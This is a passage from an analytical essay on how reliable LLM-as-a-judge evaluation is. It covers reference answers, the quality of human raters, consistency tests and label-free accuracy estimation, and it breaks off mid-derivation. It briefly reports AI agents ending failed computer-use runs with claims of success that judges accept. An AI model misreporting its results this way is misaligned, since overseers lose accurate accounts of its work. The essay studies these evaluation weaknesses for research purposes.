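Krumdick and colleagues asked financial professionals to write 160 questions with full solutions, each of which took about an hour. One asks how a two-year telephone lease affects a set of accounts under a particular accounting rule. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six language models answered all 200 questions, and each of the 1,200 answers received three human verdicts on its correctness. The researchers dropped the 14% of answers on which the annotators reached no clear verdict. Five of the six models then served as judges. In the pairwise test, a judge saw one correct and one incorrect answer, in both orders, and had to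 pick the correct one. The judge had either no reference answer, its own answer as the reference, or a reference written by a person.

Because the models had also answered the questions, the results could be split by whether the judge had known the answer. These are GPT-4o's kappas with the human verdicts:

| | No reference | Its own answer | Human-written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions GPT-4o had answered correctly | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
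| Questions GPT-4o had answered wrongly | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |

Writing its own answer first made GPT-4o a better judge on questions it answered correctly and a worse one on questions it got wrong, presumably because it then favoured answers that repeated its mistake. It can't tell from its own answer which kind of question it is facing. The other judges showed a similar pattern. On the questions it had got wrong, Phi 4, a smaller model from Microsoft, scored −0.08, slightly worse than chance, both with no reference and with its own answer as the reference. A human-written reference raised this to 0.75.

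The annotators had the same human-written solutions as the judges, which may explain part of that improvement, but a further comparison suggests it isn't the main reason. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges' overall kappa was 0.46 with no reference, 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers, which people had confirmed as correct, and 0.69 with the human-written ones. With references that people had falsified, it fell to 0.21. So a reference mainly has to be correct, and a person can ensure that by checking a model's answer instead of writing one.

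Reference answers written by a model need to be checked. Krumdick and colleagues reviewed the GPT-4-written reference answers that came with the 40 MT-Bench questions and found that 15 had a wrong result or invalid reasoning. The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones could probably answer many more of the questions, and so judge answers to them better. But developers keep writing harder questions to separate the leading models, and a judge is least likely to be able to answer those correctly.

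A judge without a reference answer or rubric also tends to be too generous. Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested judges in three languages and found that they gave too much credit to wrong answers. Adding a reference reversed up to 85% of verdicts in some settings, and a sample of human labels showed that the changes were generally improvements. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports a similar result for exams. Small judges with a rubric gave the same scores as the most expensive ones, but without it, scores rose and differed more between judges. The official answer accounted for nearly all of the rubric's effect.

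Judges can also rely too much on what the system they grade says about itself. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges of AI agents that operate a computer, and found that they wrongly accepted a run three times as often as they wrongly rejected one. Their verdicts depended much more on the agent's own account than on the screenshots, so they tended to pass failed runs that ended with a claim of success. Barnett's character Raymond makes the same mistake on an island where knights always answer correctly, knaves always answer wrongly and fools answer at random. He asks a stranger, "Are you a knight?" The stranger says yes, and Raymond believes him.

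A judge can still make mistakes when it has a correct reference answer. In one test from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a reference raised a judge's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on good and on bad answers, from 0.645 to 0.919. Some of that gain arose because correct answers in the test repeated the reference. When many outputs are acceptable, as with summaries, a single reference can lead the judge to flag correct sentences as wrong. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) describes the same problem in short-answer questions. Judges mark down correct answers that the reference omits, and averaging several judges doesn't help because they all use the same incomplete reference.

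### Would a better model break the circle?

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, argue that a machine judge cannot vouch for its own reliability. They use "semantic laundering" to mean the process by which a poorly supported claim gains credibility by passing through a trusted part of a system. Suppose an AI agent consults a tool called "risk expert", which is another language model, and it replies "high risk". The software records this reply in the same way as a result from a database, and the agent then treats it as a fact.

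Romanchuk and Bondar's "theorem of inevitable self-licensing" assumes that an agent's software treats statements from the agent and from its tools as interchangeable, accepts whatever a tool returns as an observation, and lets model-written statements influence how firmly the agent may assert a claim. If the agent makes a claim, p₁, and a second model comments on it with p₂, the software records p₂ as an observation and uses it to decide the status of p₁. One model's statement now supports another's, although no new evidence has entered the system. Romanchuk and Bondar conclude that a stronger second model wouldn't help, and that machine judging has the same flaw wherever the software doesn't distinguish the judge's statements from those it is judging.

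Consulting another model is no substitute for looking at the world. Having a model grade itself also can't show that it is stronger, since a weak model would pass the same test.

But a better model can still be a more reliable judge. GPT-4o judged well on the questions it could answer, so a model that can answer more of them should be right more often, whether or not anyone has shown it. Romanchuk and Bondar's account doesn't allow for this, because they define support for a claim as a chain of validated rules leading back to observations, and they stipulate that a language model's output is never an observation. They do count sensor readings, but a sensor can be broken, as Roxanne's might have been, and comparison with something else justifies trust in a good one. People can check a judge in the same way. The LongDS-Bench audit measured its judge's error rate, so that judge's verdicts are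 now evidence of a known strength.

The proof also concludes too quickly that one statement's support for another is circular if both came from language models. By that reasoning, a second doctor could never support a first doctor's diagnosis. A second opinion is worth less when both doctors learned from the same faulty textbook, and language models may share errors in this way, but experiments are needed to show how much. Romanchuk and Bondar limit the theorem to systems that meet their assumptions. As a remedy, they propose that software record whether each statement came from an observation, a fixed calculation or a generative model, which would be a sensible precaution with any judge, however good.

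### How thermometry began without a trusted thermometer

If every check needs a source that someone has already checked, it is hard to see how measurement could have started. The philosopher Hasok Chang's book *Inventing Temperature* describes how it started for temperature. According to NYU lecture notes on the book, also titled *Inventing Temperature*, thermometers filled with different liquids gave different readings. Where mercury read 50, alcohol read 44 and water 26. They agreed at 0 and 100 only because those marks were set at the freezing and boiling points of water.

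At most one of the liquids could be expanding evenly with temperature. To find out which, experimenters would have had to compare each liquid's volume with the true temperature, which they couldn't know without a reliable thermometer. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement. We infer a quantity X that we can't observe from a quantity Y that we can, using a law X = f(Y), but testing the law seems to require already knowing X. For a machine judge, Y is the verdict and X is the quality of the answer.

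In 1772 Jean-André De Luc mixed known amounts of hot and cold water, calculated what the temperature of the mixture should be, and measured it with mercury, alcohol and water thermometers. On a scale where water boils at 80, a mixture that should have been at 40 by his calculation read 38.6 on mercury, 33.7 on alcohol and 19.2 on water. This seemed to favour mercury. However, the calculation assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at every temperature, and later theories of heat implied otherwise. John Dalton argued that the mixtures were really warmer than De Luc had calculated, while René-Just Haüy's theory implied that they were cooler, so the temperatures De Luc used to judge the thermometers were themselves in dispute.

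Henri Victor Regnault found a test in the 1840s that needed no such theory. If a type of thermometer shows the true temperature, all thermometers of that type must at least agree with one another. Mercury thermometers failed this test at high temperatures because their readings depended on the kind of glass. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of one kind of crystal read 360.5°C, and one made of ordinary glass read 354°C. Two air thermometers, filled with air at different densities, stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340°C. Regnault then used air thermometers for temperatures above 100°C.

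The test assumes only that a real property has a single value in a given situation. It can rule out a type of thermometer but can't prove one right, because two types could each be consistent and still disagree, and the test would give no basis for choosing between them.

Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration. The later chapters, as summarised in NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, define it as a process in which each stage of knowledge builds on the one before to better serve some aim of inquiry. An imperfect instrument can help reveal its own faults, much as Chang can see the scratches on a pair of glasses while looking through them. Regnault's air thermometer contained a mercury thermometer to measure the temperature of the air in its thin connecting tubes. Regnault had found mercury unreliable at high temperatures, but the tubes held so little air that the error hardly mattered.

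Iteration isn't guaranteed to succeed. The notes compare it with Newton's method, which finds where a function equals zero by repeatedly improving a guess but can fail if the first guess is bad.

### What machine judges have instead of boiling water

Regnault tested thermometers against other thermometers, and the mercury ones failed. Roxanne's comparison could never have failed, because her belief about the tank changed only when the needle did. Several physical facts made it possible for Regnault's test to fail. Water freezes and boils at nearly fixed temperatures, whatever anyone believes. Heat expands mercury, air and glass by different amounts. An experimenter can also put two thermometers in the same bath and know that they are at the same temperature without knowing what that temperature is.

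A developer can easily check a judge's consistency by showing it the same answer twice, or under two equivalent prompts, and rejecting it if its verdicts differ. Passing this test shows little about reliability, though, because a judge can be consistently biased. Norman and colleagues found judges that consistently favoured whichever answer came first. Comparing different models is a better test only to the extent that they make different mistakes, and models trained on similar text may make the same ones.

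Judges also have some fixed points, which are cases where the right verdict is known in advance. They can come from proof checkers, executed code and answers with deliberately planted errors. The three thermometer liquids agreed at 0 and 100 degrees but differed by as much as 24 degrees halfway between. A judge may likewise do well on obviously right and obviously wrong answers but badly on those in between, so the known cases need to include answers as hard to grade as the ones in the benchmark.

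The assumption of a single value is the hardest to carry over. Krumdick and colleagues chose questions with clear right answers, yet all three annotations were definite and matched for only 54% of the answers. A quality such as helpfulness may have no single value, in which case disagreement between two judges doesn't show that either is wrong.

Thermometry may therefore be too favourable a comparison, and smell testing a fairer one. In *Sensory Measurements*, Chang and Barwich (2015) argue that tests of human perception count as measurement. Researchers using such tests must connect a reading to a quantity and agree on a standard, as they must with physical instruments, and they solve these problems by the same gradual process. The main example is smell tests, particularly in studies linking a declining sense of smell to diseases that damage the brain. The reading in these tests is a person's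 response, but it can still be checked against independent facts, because the tester knows what is in the bottle and a neurologist can examine the patient.

Machine judges for open-ended writing would have to start from human responses, as thermometry started from people's sense of hot and cold. Thermometers later corrected that sense, and a judge might in time correct the human standard used to test it. There are small signs of this already. When Krumdick and colleagues gave judges a falsified reference, a judge sometimes identified the error, rejected the reference and graded the answer correctly. But *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), which also swapped in false references, treats this behaviour as a defect. Judges disregarded the reference when it conflicted with what they had learned in training, and changing the prompt didn't reliably stop them. A judge that rejects a false reference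 because of what it learned in training may also reject a true one when what it learned is wrong. Someone has to look up the accounting rule to find out whether the rejected reference for the telephone lease was true or false.

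## How good is the human judgement that serves as the anchor?

How well a model judge agrees with people can depend heavily on which people it is compared with. SummEval, a public dataset from 2021, has 1,600 summaries that 16 systems wrote of the same 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) had a language model rate the same summaries and compared its scores with each panel's average. The correlation was between 0.43 and 0.61 with the experts, depending on which of the four qualities was rated, but only between 0.03 and 0.07 with the crowdworkers.

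### Two panels, one set of summaries

A weak judge doesn't seem to explain the low correlation with the crowd. Narayanan used six sizes of the same model as the judge, the largest 64 times the size of the smallest. The average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 for the smallest to 0.55 for the largest, while the correlation with the crowd stayed at about 0.05 or less. The experts' average ratings also barely correlated with the crowd's, at 0.01 to 0.07. But the crowdworkers were not rating at random, since each one's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four.

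The panels seem to have responded to different things. For each one, Narayanan calculated η² (eta squared), the share of the variation in ratings that goes with which system wrote the summary:

η² = Σₖ nₖ(ȳₖ − ȳ)² / Σᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is the rating of summary i, ȳ the average rating, ȳₖ the average for system k, and nₖ the number of summaries that system wrote. The experts' η² was between 0.18 and 0.34, so they rated some systems well above others. The crowd's was between 0.006 and 0.012, and random ratings would give about 0.009. The crowd's ratings varied by article more than chance would explain, but they contain no detectable information about which system writes better summaries, which is the main thing a benchmark of summarisers should show.

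The usual correction for noisy raters doesn't reveal this. It starts from a panel's reliability, here the correlation to expect between its average and that of another panel of the same kind. If two single raters correlate at R₁, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over k raters:

Rₖ = kR₁ / (1 + (k − 1)R₁)

Individual experts' coherence ratings correlated with each other at 0.56, and individual crowdworkers' at 0.49. This gives a reliability of 0.79 for the panel of three experts and 0.83 for the panel of five crowdworkers. Dividing the judge's correlation with a panel by the square root of the panel's reliability estimates the correlation without noise in the panel's average. This correction raises the correlation from 0.57 to 0.64 for the experts and from 0.030 to 0.033 for the crowdworkers. Both panels look sound by this measure, but high reliability shows only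 that the raters in a panel share a standard, which may not be the one the benchmark needs.

The result comes from one dataset, one family of judges and one prompt. The experts rated in two rounds and saw one another's first scores before the second, whereas the crowdworkers rated once and alone. So the gap may come from the procedure rather than expertise, and it doesn't show which panel was right. Narayanan examined 12 other datasets and found none that allowed the same item-by-item comparison. Narayanan also cites an older parallel in machine translation. In 2021 Markus Freitag and colleagues had professional translators assess translations from a contest that had used crowdworkers' scores, and the two methods ranked the systems quite differently.

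Merging the experts' ratings with those of the other human raters hides the difference between the two groups. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, had 17 language models rate the summaries in SummEval and estimated each summary's quality after adjusting for how strict each rater was. The estimates from the seven largest models correlated at 0.41 with those from all eight human raters, and at 0.69 with those from the three experts alone. A paper could report either figure as the judges' agreement with humans.

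### Why people disagree

Some disagreement between annotators comes from carelessness. A tired annotator misreads a number or clicks the wrong box, and would probably give a different verdict the next day. These mistakes tend to average out over several annotators, and rechecking the item usually shows who was wrong.

Even careful raters disagree when a rubric is ambiguous. If raters have to decide whether an answer is "relevant" and nobody has told them how to treat a true but unrequested remark, each will make up a rule. Hiring more raters only gives a better estimate of how common each rule is. Clarifying the rubric should remove most of this disagreement.

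People can also understand a task the same way and still differ because they care about different things. In the DICES dataset, 123 people rated the safety of one model's responses. Narayanan found that demographic groups differed more in how bad a response had to be before they called it unsafe than in which responses they objected to. Closer attention or a clearer definition of "unsafe" may not remove such a difference. A developer may still want the average rating, but a judge that matches it will be too strict for some users and too lenient for others.

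A table of labels doesn't show which of these things happened. Annotators can often say which if someone asks them to rate a few items again and explain their verdicts.

### When two verdicts are both defensible

A single rater can also find two verdicts reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. It can happen because context is missing, as when nobody can tell whether a remark was a joke between friends, or because the quality being rated, such as toxicity, is loosely defined. Most annotation tasks use forced choice, which makes the rater pick one verdict anyway.

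Suppose 100 people have to decide whether the comment "Nice work, genius" is toxic. Two groups with different opinions could produce the same labels:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only "toxic" | 20 | 35 |
| Accept only "not toxic" | 50 | 65 |
| Accept either verdict | 30 | 0 |
| Forced-choice result, toxic / not toxic | 35 / 65 | 35 / 65 |
| Would accept "toxic" | 50 | 35 |

In group A, half of the 30 people who would accept either verdict choose "toxic", which raises the number of "toxic" labels from 20 to 35. Suppose a website wants to hide any comment that at least 40% of people could reasonably call toxic. It should hide this one if its raters are like group A and leave it up if they are like group B, but the two groups' labels are identical. Guerdan and colleagues prove that the acceptable verdicts can be recovered from forced-choice labels only if raters have a separate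 option for every combination, such as a "maybe" for people who find both verdicts reasonable. Without those options, infinitely many patterns of opinion fit the same labels.

This can make a good judge look bad. A judge that found each verdict acceptable as often as group A did, but called every unclear case toxic, would answer "toxic" in 50 runs out of 100. It would appear to disagree with group A, which gave that answer 35 times out of 100. A judge that matched group B's opinions would appear to agree with group A perfectly.

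Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. Judges chosen for their forced-choice agreement with people performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen by comparing sets of acceptable verdicts. In a toxicity task, the usual method ranked the best of eight judges seventh. However, the tasks had no human data on acceptable verdicts, so Guerdan and colleagues simulated it, assuming a range of values for how often people who chose the negative verdict would also have accepted the positive one. The best of the usual measures did nearly as well as theirs until that share reached 20 to 30%, and on some tasks the usual method still picked the best judge. A developer can remedy the problem with fairly little effort by adding a "maybe" option, or by asking raters for every acceptable verdict on a small sample. In the simulations, 100 items with both a forced choice and a full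 set of acceptable verdicts gave most of the benefit.

### Three examiners and a gap in the rules

Experts can disagree about how to apply a written rule. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council graded 15 essay answers from a mock bar exam. Each had the question, the official model answer and the Council's grading regulation. Twenty-six language models graded the same answers using the same material.

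The regulation combines two judgements, whether the conclusion is correct and how good the reasoning is. A correct conclusion earns 0 to 1 points out of 10 if the reasoning is unusable, and 7 to 8 if it is good. One question concerned the limits of a company director's authority, and the model answer relied on an exception that protects outsiders who act in good faith. Three candidates reached the right conclusion without citing the exception. The regulation has no rule for this omission, and the examiners gave very different marks:

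| | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Three leading models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 to 6 |
| Second answer | 1 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 to 7 |
| Third answer | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 to 6 |

All three examiners accepted the conclusions as correct but differed over whether leaving out the exception made the reasoning unusable. Their agreement over all 15 answers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (a statistic similar to kappa that allows for any number of raters), was only 0.36. Without these three answers it was 0.73, close to the 0.79 of the three leading models. So the examiners agreed about as well as the models did wherever the model answer and the regulation determined the mark.

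None of the 26 models consistently gave marks as low as examiner A's. Twenty-two scored the three answers in or near the range of B and C, three scored between that range and A's, and one, GPT-5.4 Nano, came close to A's range. A developer who picked the judge that best matched the panel's average would therefore get one that scores like the majority, and its high agreement with that average would hide the fact that a qualified examiner thought the answers were worth almost nothing.

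The evidence is thin because it comes from three answers to one question and a single dissenting examiner. The 95% interval for the 0.36 runs from −0.09 to 0.71. Akarajaradwong and colleagues deliberately kept the examiners from comparing notes beforehand, and a short discussion might have settled the disagreement. But neither reading is a mistake under the current regulation. The Bar Council has to decide how much the omission matters before anyone can call a judge's mark for these answers right or wrong.

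### Repeating a human evaluation

If human ratings are a measurement, repeating the exercise with new raters should give a similar result. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) write in *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* that researchers in language processing almost never ask whether it would. Checking is also often impractical. When Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) looked for earlier experiments to repeat in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, only 13% of papers had sufficiently low barriers to repetition. A machine judge's agreement with a human result means little if that result would not recur.

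*Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations* (Huidrom and Belz, 2025) examines three human evaluations, each repeated by two other teams under closely matched conditions. In every case, one repeat confirmed the original result and the other contradicted it. In an evaluation of written reports of basketball games, raters in the original study and one repeat ranked a simple template-based system last on all three qualities, while raters in the other repeat ranked it first on all three.

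Huidrom and Belz then gave the raters' tasks to 12 groups of language models. The groups mostly agreed with one another, with the original study and with the repeat that confirmed it. Huidrom and Belz infer that the contradicting repeat is probably wrong, and they suggest some causes. In the basketball study, a bug may have reversed the signs of the scores. In a study of meeting summaries, the contradicting repeat's scores didn't correlate with any of the others, so they may have been matched to the wrong summaries. The raters may also have been an unusual sample. Thomson, Reiter and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Stances on Reproducibility*, also give differences between samples of raters or items as a reason why identical experiments produce different results.

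The models' support for the original is weaker than it looks, at least for the meeting summaries. Nine groups of models rated them, and their correlations with the original ran from 0.89 to 0.97. But one of the seven entries was a set of human-written summaries, which both the original raters and the models put well ahead of the rest. Among the six systems alone, the models' correlations fall to between about 0.2 and 0.6, while the human repeat that confirmed the original still correlates with it at 0.88. The models still agree with the original about which system is best. Researchers can use a tie-break like this to decide which data to search for a mistake, but they still have to do the search. Huidrom and Belz also chose evaluations whose repeats conflicted, so their cases don't show how often human evaluations fail to reproduce.

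A mix-up of the kind they suspect could also produce the SummEval result. If the crowdworkers' ratings had been attached to the wrong summaries of the right articles, the crowdworkers would still agree with one another and their ratings would still vary by article, but the ratings would be unrelated to the system that wrote each summary or to the experts' ratings. There is no direct evidence that this happened. Narayanan reproduced the published agreement figures, but that check wouldn't detect such a mix-up, because moving a summary's ratings together doesn't change how much the raters agree.

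### When checking becomes approval

Developers often save effort by showing people the judge's verdicts and asking them to correct any mistakes. People who see an answer before forming their own opinion tend to stay close to it, a tendency psychologists call anchoring. The University of New Hampshire's *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation* describes a 2024 experiment on this arrangement by Ujué Agudo and colleagues, in which people who saw the system's assessment first usually agreed with it, even when it was wrong. Dietz (2026) calls this the rubber-stamp effect in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

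Showing a reviewer the judge's verdicts can inflate agreement between them. Suppose a judge is right about 80% of answers and a careful reviewer about 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. If both give yes-or-no verdicts separately, they will agree on 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74% of answers. If the reviewer sees the judge's verdicts and approves 70% of them without thinking, agreement rises to 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.74, or 92%, though the judge is no more accurate. If the developer then uses the approved verdicts to tune the judge, the judge's mistakes become part of the standard.

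The LongDS-Bench audit avoided this by hiding the judge's verdicts from the annotators. Seeing other people's verdicts could have a similar effect. In SummEval, the experts' alpha was 0.41 in the first round, below the crowd's 0.49, and rose to 0.71 after they had seen one another's scores. They may have corrected real mistakes or deferred to their colleagues, and alpha can't distinguish between the two.

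Even with the verdict hidden, giving a long report a single mark is difficult because the reviewer must weigh many things at once, and people often change their criteria as they read more answers. Dietz proposes that people write the criteria first and the model only match answers against them. An expert reads the systems' answers in random order, with the systems' names hidden, and highlights or notes the information that a good answer needs. In Dietz's example about the avocado trade, the expert highlights a passage on criminal groups in Mexico and notes that the fruit's popularity has led to more crime. A model rewrites the note as a question that any answer can be checked against, and the expert can edit the wording.

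Dietz calls each of these items a nugget. The expert marks it as essential, desirable or something to avoid, and the software shows which passages would match it, so the expert can see whether the wording is too broad or too narrow. The model then looks for every nugget in every answer, and the matches determine the score. A reader who doubts a low score can trace it to the missing nuggets.

An expert who draws criteria from the systems' own answers may overlook something that all of them left out. At the end, the expert compares the ranking with their own impression of the systems and can change the weights, which might make the ranking fit a mistaken impression. The model's matches also need spot checks. Dietz describes a prototype and reports no trial comparing its results with those of other methods.

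### Work that people can hardly assess

Writing the criteria first helps less if the graders don't know enough to recognise a mistake. Suppose that 20 out of 100 technical reports contain a serious error and the graders notice only 10 of them. A judge that found all 20 would agree with the graders on 90% of the reports, while a worse judge that missed the same 10 would agree on 100%. Choosing a judge by its agreement with weak graders therefore favours one that misses the same errors they do, and adding more graders doesn't help if they all overlook those errors too.

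A developer can at least measure how weak the graders are by seeding some reports with errors as subtle as the real ones and counting how many the graders catch.

Graders can often assess work that they couldn't have produced if they are given a good standard. In the Thai study, eight of the models also took the exam. Grok 4.1 Fast came last of the eight, scoring 8 out of 30, but when it graded with the model answer and the regulation, its marks aligned most closely with those of the majority examiners. Eight models are too few to establish a pattern, and someone with more knowledge still had to write the model answer.

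Dividing the work into smaller questions can also help people judge it. A reviewer who can't assess a long market forecast as a whole may still be able to check whether a cited source contains the figure attributed to it, or whether a calculation is right. But such checks can miss a flaw in how the parts fit together.

People's time may be best spent where they find judging easier than models do. Cong and colleagues measured how far the ratings of each SummEval summary departed from those predicted by its overall quality and the raters' strictness. They counted a case as hard for a group if the departure was above that group's median. On consistency with the article, 75% of cases were hard for the models and 51% for the people. On coherence, 35% were hard for the models and 57% for the people. This measures how erratic the ratings were, not whether they were accurate, so it is only a rough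 guide to where people could correct a model judge.

If nobody available can assess even the parts, the score needs a non-human anchor, such as a proof checker, a test that can be run, or a later event. Later events often come too late to inform the decision the score was meant for. Some work, such as an essay on a disputed policy question, has no such anchor, and a score can show only what particular readers think of it. Partly because competent graders are scarce, researchers are interested in methods that estimate a judge's accuracy from the verdicts of several judges, without human labels.

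## Can a judge's accuracy be worked out with no human labels?

Roxanne learned nothing about her fuel gauge because she had nothing else to compare it with. A developer without human labels can at least compare verdicts, by having a judge compare the same two answers in both orders or having several judges grade the same answers. If the verdicts contradict one another, at least one must be wrong. Under stronger assumptions, the developer can work out how often each judge errs from the pattern of agreement. The methods below differ mainly in what they assume, and a developer can't always check those assumptions by collecting more verdicts.

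### Contradictions within one judge

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SAGE, a test of judges that uses no human labels. It has 650 questions with six answers each, which makes 15 pairs per question. The judge compares every pair in both orders and may declare a tie. A full run takes 19,500 verdicts and costs less than $7 with a cheap model. Feng and colleagues estimate that people would need 100 days and about $82,000 for the same work.

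SAGE reports two measures. Intra-pair instability is the share of pairs on which the judge's preference changes with the order. If yᵢⱼ is 1 when the judge prefers answer i to answer j, −1 when it prefers j and 0 for a tie, the instability on one question is

IPI = (1/15) Σ 1[yᵢⱼ ≠ −yⱼᵢ]

where the sum counts the pairs whose two verdicts don't match. The other measure, weak total order violation, is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts on a question that would have to change to leave a consistent ranking, with ties allowed. It also detects cycles. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no ranking fits all three preferences.

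In the easy version of the test, the six answers come from models of very different ability. In the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six. These are the results for three of the 13 judges, and for people:

| | Preference changed with order, easy | Preference changed with order, hard | Verdicts to change out of 30, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% | 4.1 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% | 6.7 |
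| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% | 8.9 |
| People | 14.5% | 33.2% | 6.5 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most consistent judge and Llama 3.1 8B the least consistent on hard pairs. Cycles account for little of the inconsistency. Every pair with mismatched verdicts needs at least one change, and Gemini's verdicts were mismatched on 25% of 15 pairs, so mismatches account for at least 3.75 of its 4.1 changes.

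Part of the inconsistency seems to come from standards that shift with the answers being compared. When a judge wrote one rubric for each question and applied it to every pair of answers, instability fell by 16.1% and order violations by 11.0%.

Feng and colleagues argue that these measures also provide information about accuracy. If the six answers have a correct ranking, a judge whose verdicts fit no ranking must have made at least as many mistakes as the fewest changes that would make its verdicts fit one. On the hard questions, at least 4.1 of Gemini's 30 verdicts, or about 14%, were therefore wrong on average. The measures can't set a maximum number of errors, because a judge that always preferred the longer answer would get a perfect result on both.

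To show that consistent judges also tend to be accurate, Feng and colleagues compared SAGE with two other benchmarks. Across the 13 judges, instability correlated with the error rate at 0.80 on LLMBar, which includes wrong answers written to look good, and at 0.89 on RewardBench2. Both benchmarks have labels, though, so the evidence that SAGE tracks accuracy depends on the kind of data it was meant to replace. The correlation might also weaken if developers trained judges to be consistent, since that wouldn't necessarily make the judges more accurate.

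Feng and colleagues argue against human labels because people disagree, overlook mistakes in long answers and favour answers that match their own false beliefs. Annotators agreed only 66% of the time in AlpacaFarm, an earlier dataset of preferences. The last row of the table comes from 20 graduate students who compared answers to 50 of the questions. To keep memory from affecting the results, the researchers gave the two orders of each pair to different students. The 33.2% therefore includes ordinary disagreement between people, whereas each model's figure compares the model with itself. A fair comparison would give the two orders to two different models. The study is good evidence that one person's label is a weak standard for closely matched answers, but it doesn't show that people are less consistent than Gemini.

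### Contradictions between judges

If two judges disagree about whether an answer is correct, at least one of them is wrong. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) turns this observation into a general test that needs only the judges' verdicts.

One judge's verdicts alone rule out very little about its accuracy. If a judge passes 4 answers out of 10, it may have been right about anywhere from 0 to 4 of the passes and 0 to 6 of the fails. That leaves 5 × 7 = 35 possible records, including a perfect one and one with no correct verdicts. A second judge's verdicts on the same answers make some combinations of the two judges' records impossible. The user sets a minimum standard, for example that every judge must be right about more than half of the answers that deserve a pass and more than half of those that deserve a fail. A program then checks every possible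 number of answers that deserve a pass. If none would let all the judges meet the standard, the program warns that at least one judge falls below it.

The paper's example uses 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, in which the correct verdict is "first answer", "second answer" or "tie". MT-Bench's authors, voting as a panel, gave these verdicts 5, 10 and 10 times. GPT-4 gave them 4, 18 and 3 times. The argument can be done by hand. Suppose both graders were right on more than two-thirds of the items of each kind:

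- GPT-4 chose "first answer" 4 times, so the key can contain at most 5 such items, because 4 out of 6 would be only two-thirds.
- GPT-4 chose "tie" 3 times, so the key can contain at most 4 ties.
- The panel chose "second answer" 10 times, so the key can contain at most 14 of those.

That makes 23 items at most, but there were 25. So at least one grader must have been right on no more than two-thirds of the items of at least one kind.

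Corrada-Emmanuel claims a stronger result, that at least one grader must have been below 50% on some kind of item. A follow-up, *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025), puts the limit at about 46%. Both figures are mistaken. If the correct verdict was the first answer on 6 items, the second answer on 15 and a tie on 4, the panel could have been right on 5, 10 and 4 of them, and GPT-4 on 4, 15 and 3. Neither grader would then have been below two-thirds on any kind of item. This example is also consistent with the published item-by-item record of the two graders' agreements and disagreements.

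The mistake in the example doesn't affect the principle. An alarm set at 70% would have gone off correctly, because GPT-4 recognised only 1 of the 7 ties that the majority of human experts identified.

The alarm makes no assumption about whether judges err independently, and it gives no false alarms if every item has a correct verdict. Corrada-Emmanuel compares the method to a smoke alarm, since it shows that something is wrong but can't identify the faulty judge. It also won't go off when the judges agree, because if ten judges make the same mistake on every item, their verdicts are compatible with ten perfect records.

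The test may also be at fault, as when two verdicts on an item are both defensible. Corrada-Emmanuel suggests applying the same calculation to human experts whose votes form an answer key. Readers could then see the highest accuracy all the experts could have had, which is more informative than being told they agreed 80% of the time.

### Error rates from three judges

Estimating how accurate judges are, rather than just showing that some are inaccurate, requires an assumption about how their errors are related. The standard approach comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, considered patient records where observers make mistakes and nobody knows the true entry. Their method estimates the true entries from the observers' reports, giving more weight to observers who seem reliable, then re-estimates each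 observer's reliability from those entries, and repeats both steps.

With three judges and pass-or-fail verdicts, there is a direct solution for each judge's accuracy. In *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014) worked it out for computer programs that sort items into two classes. In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, released in November 2026, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2027) apply the same idea to language models that judge AI agents.

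Let θ be the true pass rate, the share of answers that are good, and let v = θ(1 − θ). For each judge, let J be its pass rate on good answers minus its pass rate on bad ones, which equals its sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1. A perfect judge has a J of 1, a judge that guesses has a J of 0, and a judge that does worse than guessing has a negative J.

The covariance of two judges, c₁₂, measures how much more often they pass the same answer than their separate pass rates would predict. If their errors are independent, they agree more than chance predicts only because both respond to the quality of the answers. The covariance then depends on how well each judge does so:

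c₁₂ = vJ₁J₂

The third moment, T, does the same for three judges together. For each answer, take each judge's verdict (1 or 0) minus that judge's average verdict, multiply the three differences, and average the products over all the answers. With independent errors,

T = v(1 − 2θ)J₁J₂J₃

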